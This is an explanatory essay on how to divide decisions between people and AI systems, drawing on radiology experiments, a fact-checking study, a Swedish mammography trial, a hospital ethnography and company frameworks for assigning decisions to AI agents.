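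Only the second error, counting the same evidence twice, can explain why the AI made some readings worse, because it can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so she gains something. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's output pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, moving their estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. In 25.1% it pointed them in the right direction with no risk of overshooting, and their estimates ended 9.5 points closer. In the other 52.4% they were at risk of overshooting, and their estimates ended 3.2 points further away. Weighted by their shares, these effects almost cancel, which fits the finding that the average barely changed.

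The equation describes how the radiologists behaved but doesn't explain why. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about what the AI could do. Before starting, they saw figures on its accuracy and 50 example cases with its output, but that is much less experience than they would get from years of daily use.

The AI may also draw radiologists' attention away from information that only they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which radiologists got less value from the clinical history when they also saw the AI's prediction. Some reduction is rational, since the history adds less when the image is read better, but the reduction was about 2.6 times what Bayes' rule would justify. The radiologists kept working but engaged less with the history. In the experiment by Agarwal and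 colleagues, the AI did not significantly change the average benefit of the history. The INSEAD experiment found the loss mainly in cases where the history should have mattered most, so an average could easily miss it. If the loss is real, it weakens a main reason for keeping a person in the loop, which is that the person can use information the AI lacks.

### Giving each scan to the AI or to a radiologist

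Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most scans should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its output helped radiologists, but they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did better still without seeing its output. A radiologist using the AI did better than either one alone in few cases.

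They then calculated the cheapest arrangement for each scan at different costs of missing a disease. Their main example was cloudy areas in the lungs. A radiologist's reading cost $10 and the AI's cost nothing. From the radiologists' own choices, they inferred that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a miss. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. If a miss was expensive enough, radiologists were involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI. Compared with giving every scan to a radiologist, choosing the cheapest arrangement for each one led to fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of reading time per patient.

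If radiologists were perfect Bayesians, the calculation would assign many more cases to radiologists with AI once a miss cost more than $100. The case for separating the work of radiologists and AI therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make the errors seen in the experiment. Training might correct those errors, but the researchers leave that to future work.

The calculation also considers one condition at a time, while a radiologist looks at the whole chest. If the AI's prediction is confident for the lungs but uncertain for the heart, someone still has to read the scan. A more serious problem is that the radiologists in the experiment saw a normal mix of patients. If a hospital sent them only the scans that were hard for the AI, they would know this and might read differently. Like the 87% in the photograph experiment, the gains were calculated, and nobody observed a department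 working this way. Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the results in a 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which had not been peer reviewed.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). They blame the disappointing results of AI assistance on a mixture of distrust of the AI and dependence on it. Letting AI decide on scans without a doctor would be a large change, since the tools that US regulators approve normally support a doctor's decision.

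### What to measure before automating

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to predict what happens when people see only selected cases, then tested the predictions on a fact-checking task. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with a probability from the language model GPT-4o beside each one. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. About 65% of the statements were true.

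The method needs only one curve, V(x), which is the share of cases people get right when they see the AI state a probability of x. The researchers compare it with the AI's own accuracy, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. For example, if the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, anyone who answers "true" will be right 81% of the time. The AI should decide cases where V(x) is lower than its own accuracy, because people are making the result worse, and a person should decide cases where V(x) is higher.

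In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but which did better depended on the AI's stated probability that a statement was true. At 24%, people were right about 73% of the time, while always answering "false" would have scored 76%. At 57%, people scored 64% and the AI 57%. At 81%, people scored 79% and the AI 81%. The best rule was to let the AI decide below 33% and above 69%, and let people decide in between.

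A second stage with new participants compared this rule with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

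Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced complementarity, though the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from choosing which cases went to people and which to the AI, both for amateurs checking facts and for professionals reading X-rays. Showing the AI's output for the uncertain cases made the radiologists less accurate but made almost no difference to the fact-checkers' accuracy.

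People followed the AI too little in both experiments, but apparently for different reasons. The fact-checkers trusted the AI about as much as they should have but were far too confident in their own judgment. Of the statements they said were certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to help. This is a guess based on two experiments with different tasks and AI systems. If it is right, radiologists need to learn how good the AI is, while amateurs need a better sense of how often they are wrong.

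The amateur fact-checkers also worked less when the AI's probability was more decisive, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated 100% likely to be true than on one rated 50%. Overall, they took 44.6 seconds per statement with the AI's probability and 48.3 without it, whereas the radiologists were slightly slower with AI.

On average, the reduced effort did little harm, because people cut back mostly where the AI was likely to be right. The exception was statements that the AI rated as probably false, where people's own evidence became less reliable. The researchers estimate that this would reduce the accuracy of people's unaided judgement by 2.7 points. This is a problem for an organisation that employs people to catch the AI's confident mistakes, because people put the least effort into cases where the AI is confident.

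The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on the selection of cases or the wording of the AI's message. This assumption was not exactly true. People without the AI did better than the method predicted, probably because statements that the AI finds easy are a little easier for people too. Still, all five predictions that the researchers tested were within 1.6 points of the results.

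An organisation choosing between automating and assisting therefore has to measure three things on its own cases: how often the AI is right at each probability it states, how often it states each probability, and how often staff are right when they see that probability. The AI's overall accuracy doesn't provide any of these. In fact-checking, the AI and the people were equally accurate overall, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown how to divide the work.

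The best way to divide decisions between people and AI depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. Sol alone got 86.4% of statements right. The best rule gave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, the predicted accuracy was 83.0%, so requiring human approval each time would make the results worse than using Sol alone. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o, which was not tested in a new experiment.

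### A deferral rule in numbers

Both kinds of mistake are treated as equally bad in fact-checking, but not in medicine. Consider an example with invented numbers, where the penalty is 10 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.05 for each reading by a radiologist. The radiologist detects 90% of sick patients (her sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (her specificity).

The AI gives each patient a probability of disease, p. If it then calls the patient healthy, the expected loss is 10p. If it calls the patient sick, the expected loss is 1 − p. It chooses the smaller, so:

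loss with the AI alone = min(10p, 1 − p)

The radiologist costs 0.05 every time. She misses a tenth of sick patients and raises a false alarm for a tenth of healthy ones:

loss with the radiologist = 0.05 + 0.1 × 10p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.9p

| Probability of disease | The AI alone | The radiologist | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | about 0.15 | The AI |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 | The radiologist |
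| 0.95 | 0.05 | about 1.0 | The AI |

When the probability of disease is 0.005, the AI calls the patient healthy and is almost always right. The radiologist's reading would add 0.05 to the loss, as much as the AI's expected mistakes, and her false alarms would add more. At 0.95, the AI calls the patient sick. The radiologist would wrongly clear one in ten of the sick patients in this group, adding 10 to the loss each time. At 0.10, the AI has no good option, because calling everyone healthy misses one patient in ten and calling everyone sick raises false alarms for the other nine. The radiologist can tell many of these patients apart, which reduces the expected loss by far more than the 0.05 her reading adds.

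Setting the two losses equal gives the full rule. The radiologist should read every scan with a probability between about 1.6% and 45%, and the AI should decide the rest. The range lies towards the low end because the loss from a miss is so large. Sending the radiologist only the cases near 50% would leave the AI to decide many cases that the radiologist should read.

This rule assumes that the AI is well calibrated, so that 10% of the patients it rates at 10% are sick. If patients rated at 0.5% had a 5% risk, the AI would still call them healthy, and its expected loss would be 0.50, compared with about 0.20 for the radiologist. The rule would send these scans to the wrong reader, and no one could detect the mistake from the scores alone.

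It also assumes that the radiologist is equally accurate at every p, but scans that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. At 0.10, she remains the better choice until her sensitivity and specificity both fall to about 55%. The decision at 0.95 is less secure, because scans with obvious disease may be easy for her as well. If her reading cost nothing, she would match the AI by being right about 99.5% of the time. With a reading cost of 0.05, she would have to be perfect to match it.

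### The Swedish screening trial

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, but it never cleared a woman by itself. This is more cautious than the rule in the worked example, because every case still gets some human attention whatever its score.

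Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI or to ordinary double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the first results showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected. If workload means the number of readings, it fell from two per woman to about 1.1. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that false positives did not increase.

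Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because screening also picks up some that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it.

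The trial set out to show that the AI arrangement would raise the rate by less than 20%. The rate with the AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.20, so the arrangement passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. Press coverage such as ecancer's, which credits the AI with reducing these diagnoses by 12%, presents that estimate as a settled result.

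Other results favour the AI more clearly. Screening with it caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with the AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but they present these counts as descriptive, and the counts are too small to prove much.

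A trial like this can show what happens to patients, which the X-ray experiment could not. In the experiment, the right answer was the opinion of five specialists looking at the same images, whereas in MASAI a cancer that every reader had missed could still be found within two years. The MASAI radiologists were also making real decisions in a screening programme, where cancer is rare and a mistake can be fatal. Because the trial compared two complete arrangements, its results include any change in how radiologists read once they knew the AI had chosen which scans needed a second reader. Agarwal and colleagues had to leave any such change out of their calculation.

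In MASAI, the AI both assigned the readers and marked the images, so the trial cannot show which of these led to the extra cancers being found. Marks on an image are a form of the assistance that did not help on average in the X-ray experiment. The two results do not contradict each other, because the systems, scans and diseases were different, and MASAI had no group in which radiologists saw the marks without the change in how readers were assigned. It also had no group in which the AI cleared low-risk women alone, so it neither supports nor refutes full automation of those cases.

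The 44% saving would not carry over to places where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to remove. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls for further studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness, in a statement from *The Lancet* reprinted in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

A lower reading workload does not necessarily mean the woman gets an answer sooner, because her decision cycle includes the wait for a reading, the letter and, if something looks wrong, the appointment for further tests. Fewer readings should shorten the queue where radiologists are scarce, unless the programme uses the time saved to screen more women or employ fewer radiologists. Counts of readings and cancers don't show what radiologists do when the AI marks an area where they see nothing wrong, which is easier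 to learn by watching them work.

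## How three hospital departments handled AI findings they could not explain

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes what radiologists did when an AI result contradicted their reading. They worked at a large teaching hospital in a US city, which the researchers call Urbanside. Three departments there used AI, one to diagnose lung cancer, one to diagnose breast cancer, and one to judge how far children's bones had developed. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists. They took notes on over 1,000 cases, with and without AI, and held 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were training students, so the researchers could note doubts that never reached the final report.

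Each department used a different AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, and in published studies their accuracy was close to that of radiologists. None gave reasons for its results. The researchers call this *opacity*, meaning that a doctor has no practical way to find out why the tool produced a result. In every department, the radiologist formed her own view before considering the AI's result.

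### A lung scan, a mammogram and an X-ray of a hand

A CT scan of the chest can show hundreds of small white circles. Most are normal tissue or bone, but a few may be nodules, which can be cancerous. The radiologist scrolls through thick slices of the scan and then thin ones, following each suspicious spot to see whether it continues from slice to slice like a blood vessel or ends abruptly like a nodule. When she has finished, she clicks an icon and the AI circles the nodules it has found. In most of the cases the researchers watched, its result differed from hers, usually because it had circled spots she hadn't reported.

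She then went back to each of those spots, zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the surrounding tissue and looked at the patient's earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call such steps *AI interrogation practices*, ways for experts to relate the AI's claims to what they already know. One radiologist found three circles he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another checked two circles and recognised normal bone. Neither learned why the AI had circled those spots, but they could still settle the disagreement because each circle marked a place on the scan that they could examine.

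Each breast radiologist typically assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each one. Their AI marked suspicious areas on the mammogram. Its result differed from the radiologist's in the large majority of observed cases, again mostly because it marked extra areas. The radiologists usually glanced at these and dismissed them as false alarms. They also didn't cancel a biopsy just because the AI had not marked an area that worried them. The AI therefore had little chance of changing a diagnosis in either direction.

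One radiologist recalled a woman for more images because of an area that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague read the new images and judged the area benign. The woman might have avoided the extra visit if the first radiologist had given the AI more weight. However, the researchers had no long-term health records to show who was right, and a missing mark is reassuring only if the tool seldom misses cancer.

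To assess a child's bone age, a paediatric radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. She then reports whether the child's development is normal. The radiologists considered the task fairly easy. Their AI entered a more precise figure in the report, such as 11 years and 8 months. Its figure roughly matched their own estimate in only about a third of cases. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the AI's figure was close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

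Published studies had found that this tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases. Its age estimates could still have often differed from theirs, because two estimates a year apart can both fall within the normal range. Some of the differences that puzzled the paediatric radiologists may therefore have made no difference to the child's diagnosis.

### Why only the chest radiologists used the results

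Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' approach *engaged augmentation*. These doctors worked out how the AI's result related to their own and were willing to change their minds, even if they ended up rejecting the AI's result. In *unengaged augmentation*, doctors open the result but ignore it or accept it without much thought. A hospital could not tell the two apart from its records of final diagnoses, because doctors can override the AI after considering its result carefully or agree with it after barely considering it.

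The researchers suggest that engagement depends on how far the AI can reduce a doctor's uncertainty, how much time she has, and how much other evidence she can use to check it. The chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule. Their AI pointed to possible nodules, and they had a detailed scan to search again. The breast radiologists could zoom in and compare earlier images, but they had very little time. They also found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it, and a mark on the image helped little with that judgement. The paediatric radiologists had only an X-ray and a textbook, and they had already used both. They couldn't use an AI estimate such as 11 years and 8 months to work out which bone to look at again.

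These explanations are plausible, but the study cannot show which difference between the departments mattered most, because they differed in several ways at once and each used only one tool for one task. The breast radiologists had a low opinion of their AI, but it was a tool from 2019. In the later Swedish screening trial, mammography with AI found more cancers without increasing false positives.

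The researchers argue that unengaged augmentation is close to automation, even with a person in the loop. That is true of a doctor who accepts whatever the AI produces, but it describes the breast and paediatric radiologists poorly, because they mostly kept their first opinion. They were in effect working without AI, with an extra step added.

The study also does not show that engagement led to better diagnoses. The chest radiologists felt more certain after checking the AI's circles, but the researchers did not measure whether accuracy improved. They also warn that doctors who routinely endorse an AI's results may reproduce its errors.

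### How opacity added time

At Urbanside, the AI's opinion reduced a doctor's uncertainty when it agreed with her, as second opinions usually do. When it differed, she was at first less certain, because she had a new reason to doubt her reading and no way to judge how good that reason was. If a colleague had disagreed, she could have asked what he had seen. Doctors also consult colleagues only when they are in real doubt, whereas the AI gave an opinion on every case, including simple ones. Lebovitz and colleagues report that radiologists in all three departments spent extra time as a result.

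The order of work also meant that the AI had little chance to save time. Its effect on the time per case is roughly:

extra time = time to view the result + (share of cases that differ × time to settle one) − search time saved

At Urbanside the AI saved almost no search time, because the radiologist had finished searching before she opened the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that a breast radiologist takes 5 seconds to view the AI's marks, which differ from her reading in 80% of cases. If she spends a minute on each difference, the AI adds an average of 53 seconds per patient, or about 88 minutes for 100 patients. If she dismisses each difference in 5 seconds, it adds 15 minutes for the same 100 patients. Anyone with that many mammograms to read would be tempted to dismiss the differences quickly, particularly if she expected most of the marks to be false alarms.

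The AI also affected waiting time. One chest radiologist had come to rely on it enough to delay a diagnosis when a technical fault stopped the results from loading. She messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited. Eventually, she reluctantly wrote the report without the AI.

The researchers observed this extra time and heard about it in interviews, but they did not measure it against a period without AI. None of the departments had an AI that explained its results. The study therefore provides good evidence that unexplained results can slow a decision, but it cannot show how much of the extra time came from the lack of explanation and how much came from getting a conflicting opinion at all. A chest radiologist who knew why the AI had circled a spot would presumably still want to look at it.

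The delay in the X-ray experiment was only 4%, but those radiologists had no circles to check. If hospitals buy AI because vendors promise faster work, managers may cut the time allowed for each case. Lebovitz and colleagues expect this to encourage unengaged use, and what happened in the breast department suggests they are right.

### Why a high accuracy score does not settle a disagreement

A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought explanations were unnecessary, because users would accept a tool once they saw that it performed well. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, the same research team (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examined how hospitals establish that a tool performs well. The team followed 23 managers at Urbanside, most of them practising radiologists, who were evaluating five AI tools in 2019. The team observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

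Developers train and test such tools against *ground truth*, a set of cases whose answers they treat as correct. The term normally means information that objective evidence has shown to be true, as Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina explain in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023). But in radiology, the answers are often other radiologists' opinions.

| Tool | Reported score (1 is perfect) | Source of the "correct" answers | After Urbanside's pilot |
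|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists' assessments | Taken further |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines drawn by experts and approved by a neuroradiologist | Taken further |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Taken further |
| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Unclear |

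All five tools did worse in the hospital's own pilots than the managers had expected. One tool's outline of a brain tumour included half the scalp. When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the scores measured what experts had concluded (*know-what*) but not how experts reach a conclusion (*know-how*). The ultrasound tool, for example, used two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical details.

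The radiologists in the mammogram tool's evaluation did not look at patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted people and AI to have the same information. At Urbanside, reading a mammogram without earlier images would count as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues treat the omission as a flaw in the ground truth, although they also list biopsies as the source of the ground truth. If biopsies supplied the correct answers, the flaw is in the comparison with radiologists. The tool reportedly beat radiologists by 0.11, but those radiologists may have been working without earlier images, a basic part of their method.

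The pilots had a similar weakness, which the managers came to recognize. Urbanside's own radiologists supplied most of the answers counted as correct, so a poor result showed that a tool's answers differed from theirs but not that the tool was wrong. Some radiologists use different textbooks for bone age, and no outside test can determine which estimate is right. A doctor who disagrees with the bone age tool may be disagreeing with the three radiologists whose assessments were used to train it.

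The managers hesitated over the two tools whose developers had used biopsies. Better ground truth existed for breast cancer, but it was expensive and slow to collect, and the managers distrusted a pilot that relied mostly on one radiologist's judgement. They went ahead with the brain tumour tool because their existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that almost any alternative would be better. They accepted the triage tool because it only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still make each diagnosis.

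A high accuracy score is still some evidence that the AI is right, especially when the score was measured against biopsy results. A radiologist who overrides a well-tested tool every day should consider why she disagrees with it so often. But the score is an average over many patients, so it can't settle her decision about a particular patient, for whom she often has information the tool never had.

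### Whether explanations save time

The bone age software could have produced maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced its estimate, but Urbanside had not installed that feature. More recent experiments suggest that such explanations can speed people up or slow them down, depending on what the explanations help them do.

Explanations slowed decisions in an online experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* The 283 participants, who were not experts, predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. As at Urbanside, they decided once before seeing the AI's suggestion and once after. Compared with a suggestion alone, highlighting the important data made the second decision take 1.9 times as long, a bar chart 3.2 times and a written explanation 4.0 times. The second decision took about half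 as long when the AI agreed with a participant's first choice as when it disagreed.

Spillner and colleagues think participants spent much of the extra time reading. This did not make them much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Among those with no experience of AI, a written explanation led 77% to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong, but 73% also switched when the AI was wrong and they were right. Many participants barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, in a case where the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, and 87% of the people shown it missed the instruction.

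*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations saved time for six eye doctors looking for early signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The doctors took 15.2 seconds per image unaided, 15.9 with the AI's verdict and confidence, and 11.7 when the AI also drew boxes around the areas that had most influenced its verdict. Their accuracy was 61% unaided, 76% with the verdict and confidence, and 79% with the boxes added.

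Three of the six doctors had also co-written the paper, and two-thirds of the images showed disease, far more than in ordinary screening. Even so, the difference from the online experiment makes sense, because the eye doctors didn't have to record an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the boxes could shorten their search for tiny lesions. The online participants had already made a choice, and the explanation added to what they had to read. At Urbanside, a radiologist had already finished her search, so boxes on a hand X-ray could not have shortened it, though they might have helped her settle a disagreement.

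The quality of the AI's results also matters. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) tested AI recommendations, but not explanations, with technicians who classify sleep stages from overnight recordings. The recommendations saved them about 13% of their time, or 17 minutes on a two-hour job. But on conventional recordings, the technicians took 0.3 seconds longer over a wrong recommendation than a right one, about as much as they saved on average.

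There is little evidence from doctors on how long it takes to settle a disagreement. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians thinking aloud spent between 17 and just over 30 seconds on each explanation, depending on its type. That would be a large share of a three-minute mammogram reading. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 participants who commented wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder about a case or reconsider it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found that radiologists were more willing to adopt an AI that provided explanations, but that more detailed explanations were harder to use. It recommends letting doctors choose the level of detail for each case.

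Some designers slow people down on purpose. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes experiments with checklists and with timers that stop users from answering too quickly. When the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations, though they disliked the obstacles. Urbanside similarly requires a radiologist to form her own view before seeing the AI's. This protects her from simply copying the AI, but it may also make her harder to persuade when the AI is right. In the online experiment, participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it.

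## How companies divide decisions and settle conflicts between models and experts

Each department at Urbanside had one AI tool for one task, so its managers could test the tool on their own scans. A large company may use AI for hundreds of different decisions, from wording an advertisement to managing a power failure, and its managers can't run a careful trial for each. They need a general rule for dividing decisions between people and AI, and a way to settle disagreements between experienced staff and the people who build the models about what makes a good decision.

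### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from the Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) at MIT's business school, proposes a rule called the AI Decision Matrix. The matrix sorts decisions by *ambiguity*, or how unclear the answer is from the data, and by *risk*, or how much damage a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. The center's researchers held 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law.

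The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. An agent is software that can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little human help.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | The AI acts and a person watches for patterns | Choosing which customers a marketing campaign should reach |
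| Consequential | Low | High | The AI acts within limits set by people, who handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | The AI produces options and people choose among them | Drafting ideas for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | People lead, with analysis and recommendations from the AI | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

MIT CISR argues that companies can let AI make some high-risk decisions if the right answer is clear, because people can then set reliable limits in advance. One NZ's leaders, for example, decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. They used that limit to work out which customer requests the AI could handle alone, and they tried each agent on a small group before extending it. The agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. According to MIT CISR, having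 a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it.

One NZ does not follow the matrix exactly. Choosing the audience for a campaign is a routine decision, yet marketing staff still review the AI agent's choice before a campaign starts. The agent cut the time needed to create an audience by 60%, but MIT CISR does not say how long the review takes. The company has also gradually automated more of its network management, although the matrix puts people in charge of it.

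Placing a decision in the matrix also takes judgement. A bank manager who looks only at the 10% cut-off would call the mortgage in the earlier example a low-ambiguity decision, while the loan officer who has read the hospital letter would see two reasonable answers. They could not use the matrix to settle their disagreement, because they would first have to agree on how to classify the loan. Classifications can also go out of date. One NZ's marketing teams began by using agents to draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR regards as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions.

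More seriously, the matrix leaves out how good the AI is compared with the staff. In the fact-checking calculation by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, far fewer statements went to people when the model was stronger, although the statements were no less ambiguous or risky. Their method also assigned cases individually, whereas the matrix treats every case of a given type the same way. A company could use the matrix to decide where it could tolerate errors, but it would still need accuracy figures to decide who should handle which cases. In some fields, the law requires a person's involvement anyway.

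One NZ also requires a named business owner for every agent. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, and a finance leader who worked with the AI team managed it day to day. MIT CISR reports that this arrangement reduced coordination work and sped up progress, but it gives no figures. Its account relies on an interview with the company's AI director, its own earlier research and material that the company approved.

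### Dividing one decision into phases

Managers can also divide the work within a single decision. In *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis describe a "human–AI autonomy loop" with four phases: frame, evaluate, commit and enact. They argue that AI is most useful for gathering and organising data, and that people matter most when a decision involves context, values and responsibility.

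A retail chain might use the framework to decide whether to close a shop. In the *frame* phase, managers would agree on what they want, such as higher profit this year or a continued presence in the town, before they see the AI's forecasts. In the *evaluate* phase, the AI would forecast sales, and managers would compare its forecast with the results of earlier closures. In the *commit* phase, they would choose an option and record the reason for it and its purpose. In the *enact* phase, the AI might reschedule deliveries within fixed limits while managers recorded every case in which they overrode it. Those records would affect what data the company collected for its next decision, which is why the framework is a loop.

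Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis built the framework from the answers of 122 senior managers at large Italian organisations, out of 1,256 people they invited to answer ten open questions by e-mail. They call the replies interviews, although vague answers are harder to probe by e-mail than in conversation. Almost 88% of the respondents had advanced experience with AI, so the sample probably leaves out managers who had tried it and given up.

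Many respondents described limiting the AI. Some withheld certain areas of company knowledge from it, and others barred it from certain questions. One described a conflict of aims, in which managers sometimes ignored the AI's suggestions "not because they're wrong, but because they're misaligned". Other managers welcomed disagreement with the AI because it made them think harder. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis conclude that companies should deliberately create some of this friction. They suggest holding meetings without AI at the start of a decision, recording the reasons for overrides in writing, and having a second team interpret the same AI output independently.

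Each of these measures takes time, and the researchers did not measure how much. The extra time could be worthwhile, since obstacles that forced people to think reduced over-reliance in some of the experiments described earlier. But a company that added every measure to every decision would lose much of the speed it wanted from the AI, so it would still need something like the matrix to choose which decisions should get the extra work.

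The two frameworks give different advice about when people should set the goal. MIT CISR's lets a marketing team work out a campaign's goals while experimenting with an AI. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis would have the team write down its goals first, because they think an AI's suggestions can narrow what people consider relevant. Neither study tests which approach produces better campaigns.

Neither study measures whether its way of assigning decisions works. Both rely mainly on what managers said about their own companies, and managers have an obvious reason to say that they remain in charge. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis acknowledge this problem and warn of "symbolic autonomy", in which managers defend their independence while their actual influence shrinks. A proper test would compare the results of similar decisions assigned in different ways. It would also have to account for differences between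 managers, since the 140 executives in the study described earlier responded differently to the same AI recommendation.

### Bank managers and data scientists

Companies that build their own models employ data scientists, who bring their own ideas about how to make a decision. Joshi and Chakraborty argue in *AI in the Garbage Cans* that research on AI in organisations has paid too little attention to these data scientists. They cite ethnographies, including the Urbanside study and van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman's (2021) study of hiring, as evidence that experts often do not accept an AI's recommendations even when they are keen to try it. At Urbanside, this was less true of the chest department than of the other two.

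Joshi and Chakraborty studied how data scientists and managers worked together on models at three large banks between 2018 and 2020, using 600 hours of observation and informal interviews and 67 formal interviews. Both groups wanted to make rational decisions, but managers defined a problem and then looked for an efficient solution, while data scientists looked for patterns in the data and then asked which business problem a pattern might solve.

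Suppose a manager wants fewer late payments on small-business loans and asks for a model that predicts them. While working on it, a data scientist notices that firms whose deposits become irregular often move to another bank within months, so she proposes predicting those moves instead. The manager thinks this isn't what anyone asked for, but the data scientist thinks the bank has been working on the wrong problem. They have different standards for what makes a problem worth solving.

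In many companies, the group with more status or authority wins such an argument. Joshi and Chakraborty note that this does not work when the two groups are roughly equal, as they may be now that data science has become a prestigious profession. They add that if managers dominate, data scientists may end up giving scientific respectability to decisions they consider unjustified, while data scientists who dominate may find clever solutions to problems that the business doesn't have.

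Training each group in the other's work could reduce conflict, but it could go too far. A data scientist who learned to think like a bank manager would argue with managers less, but might also stop finding problems that managers had overlooked. Joshi and Chakraborty therefore want companies to keep some conflict. They admit that a new goal found in the data may be the wrong one.

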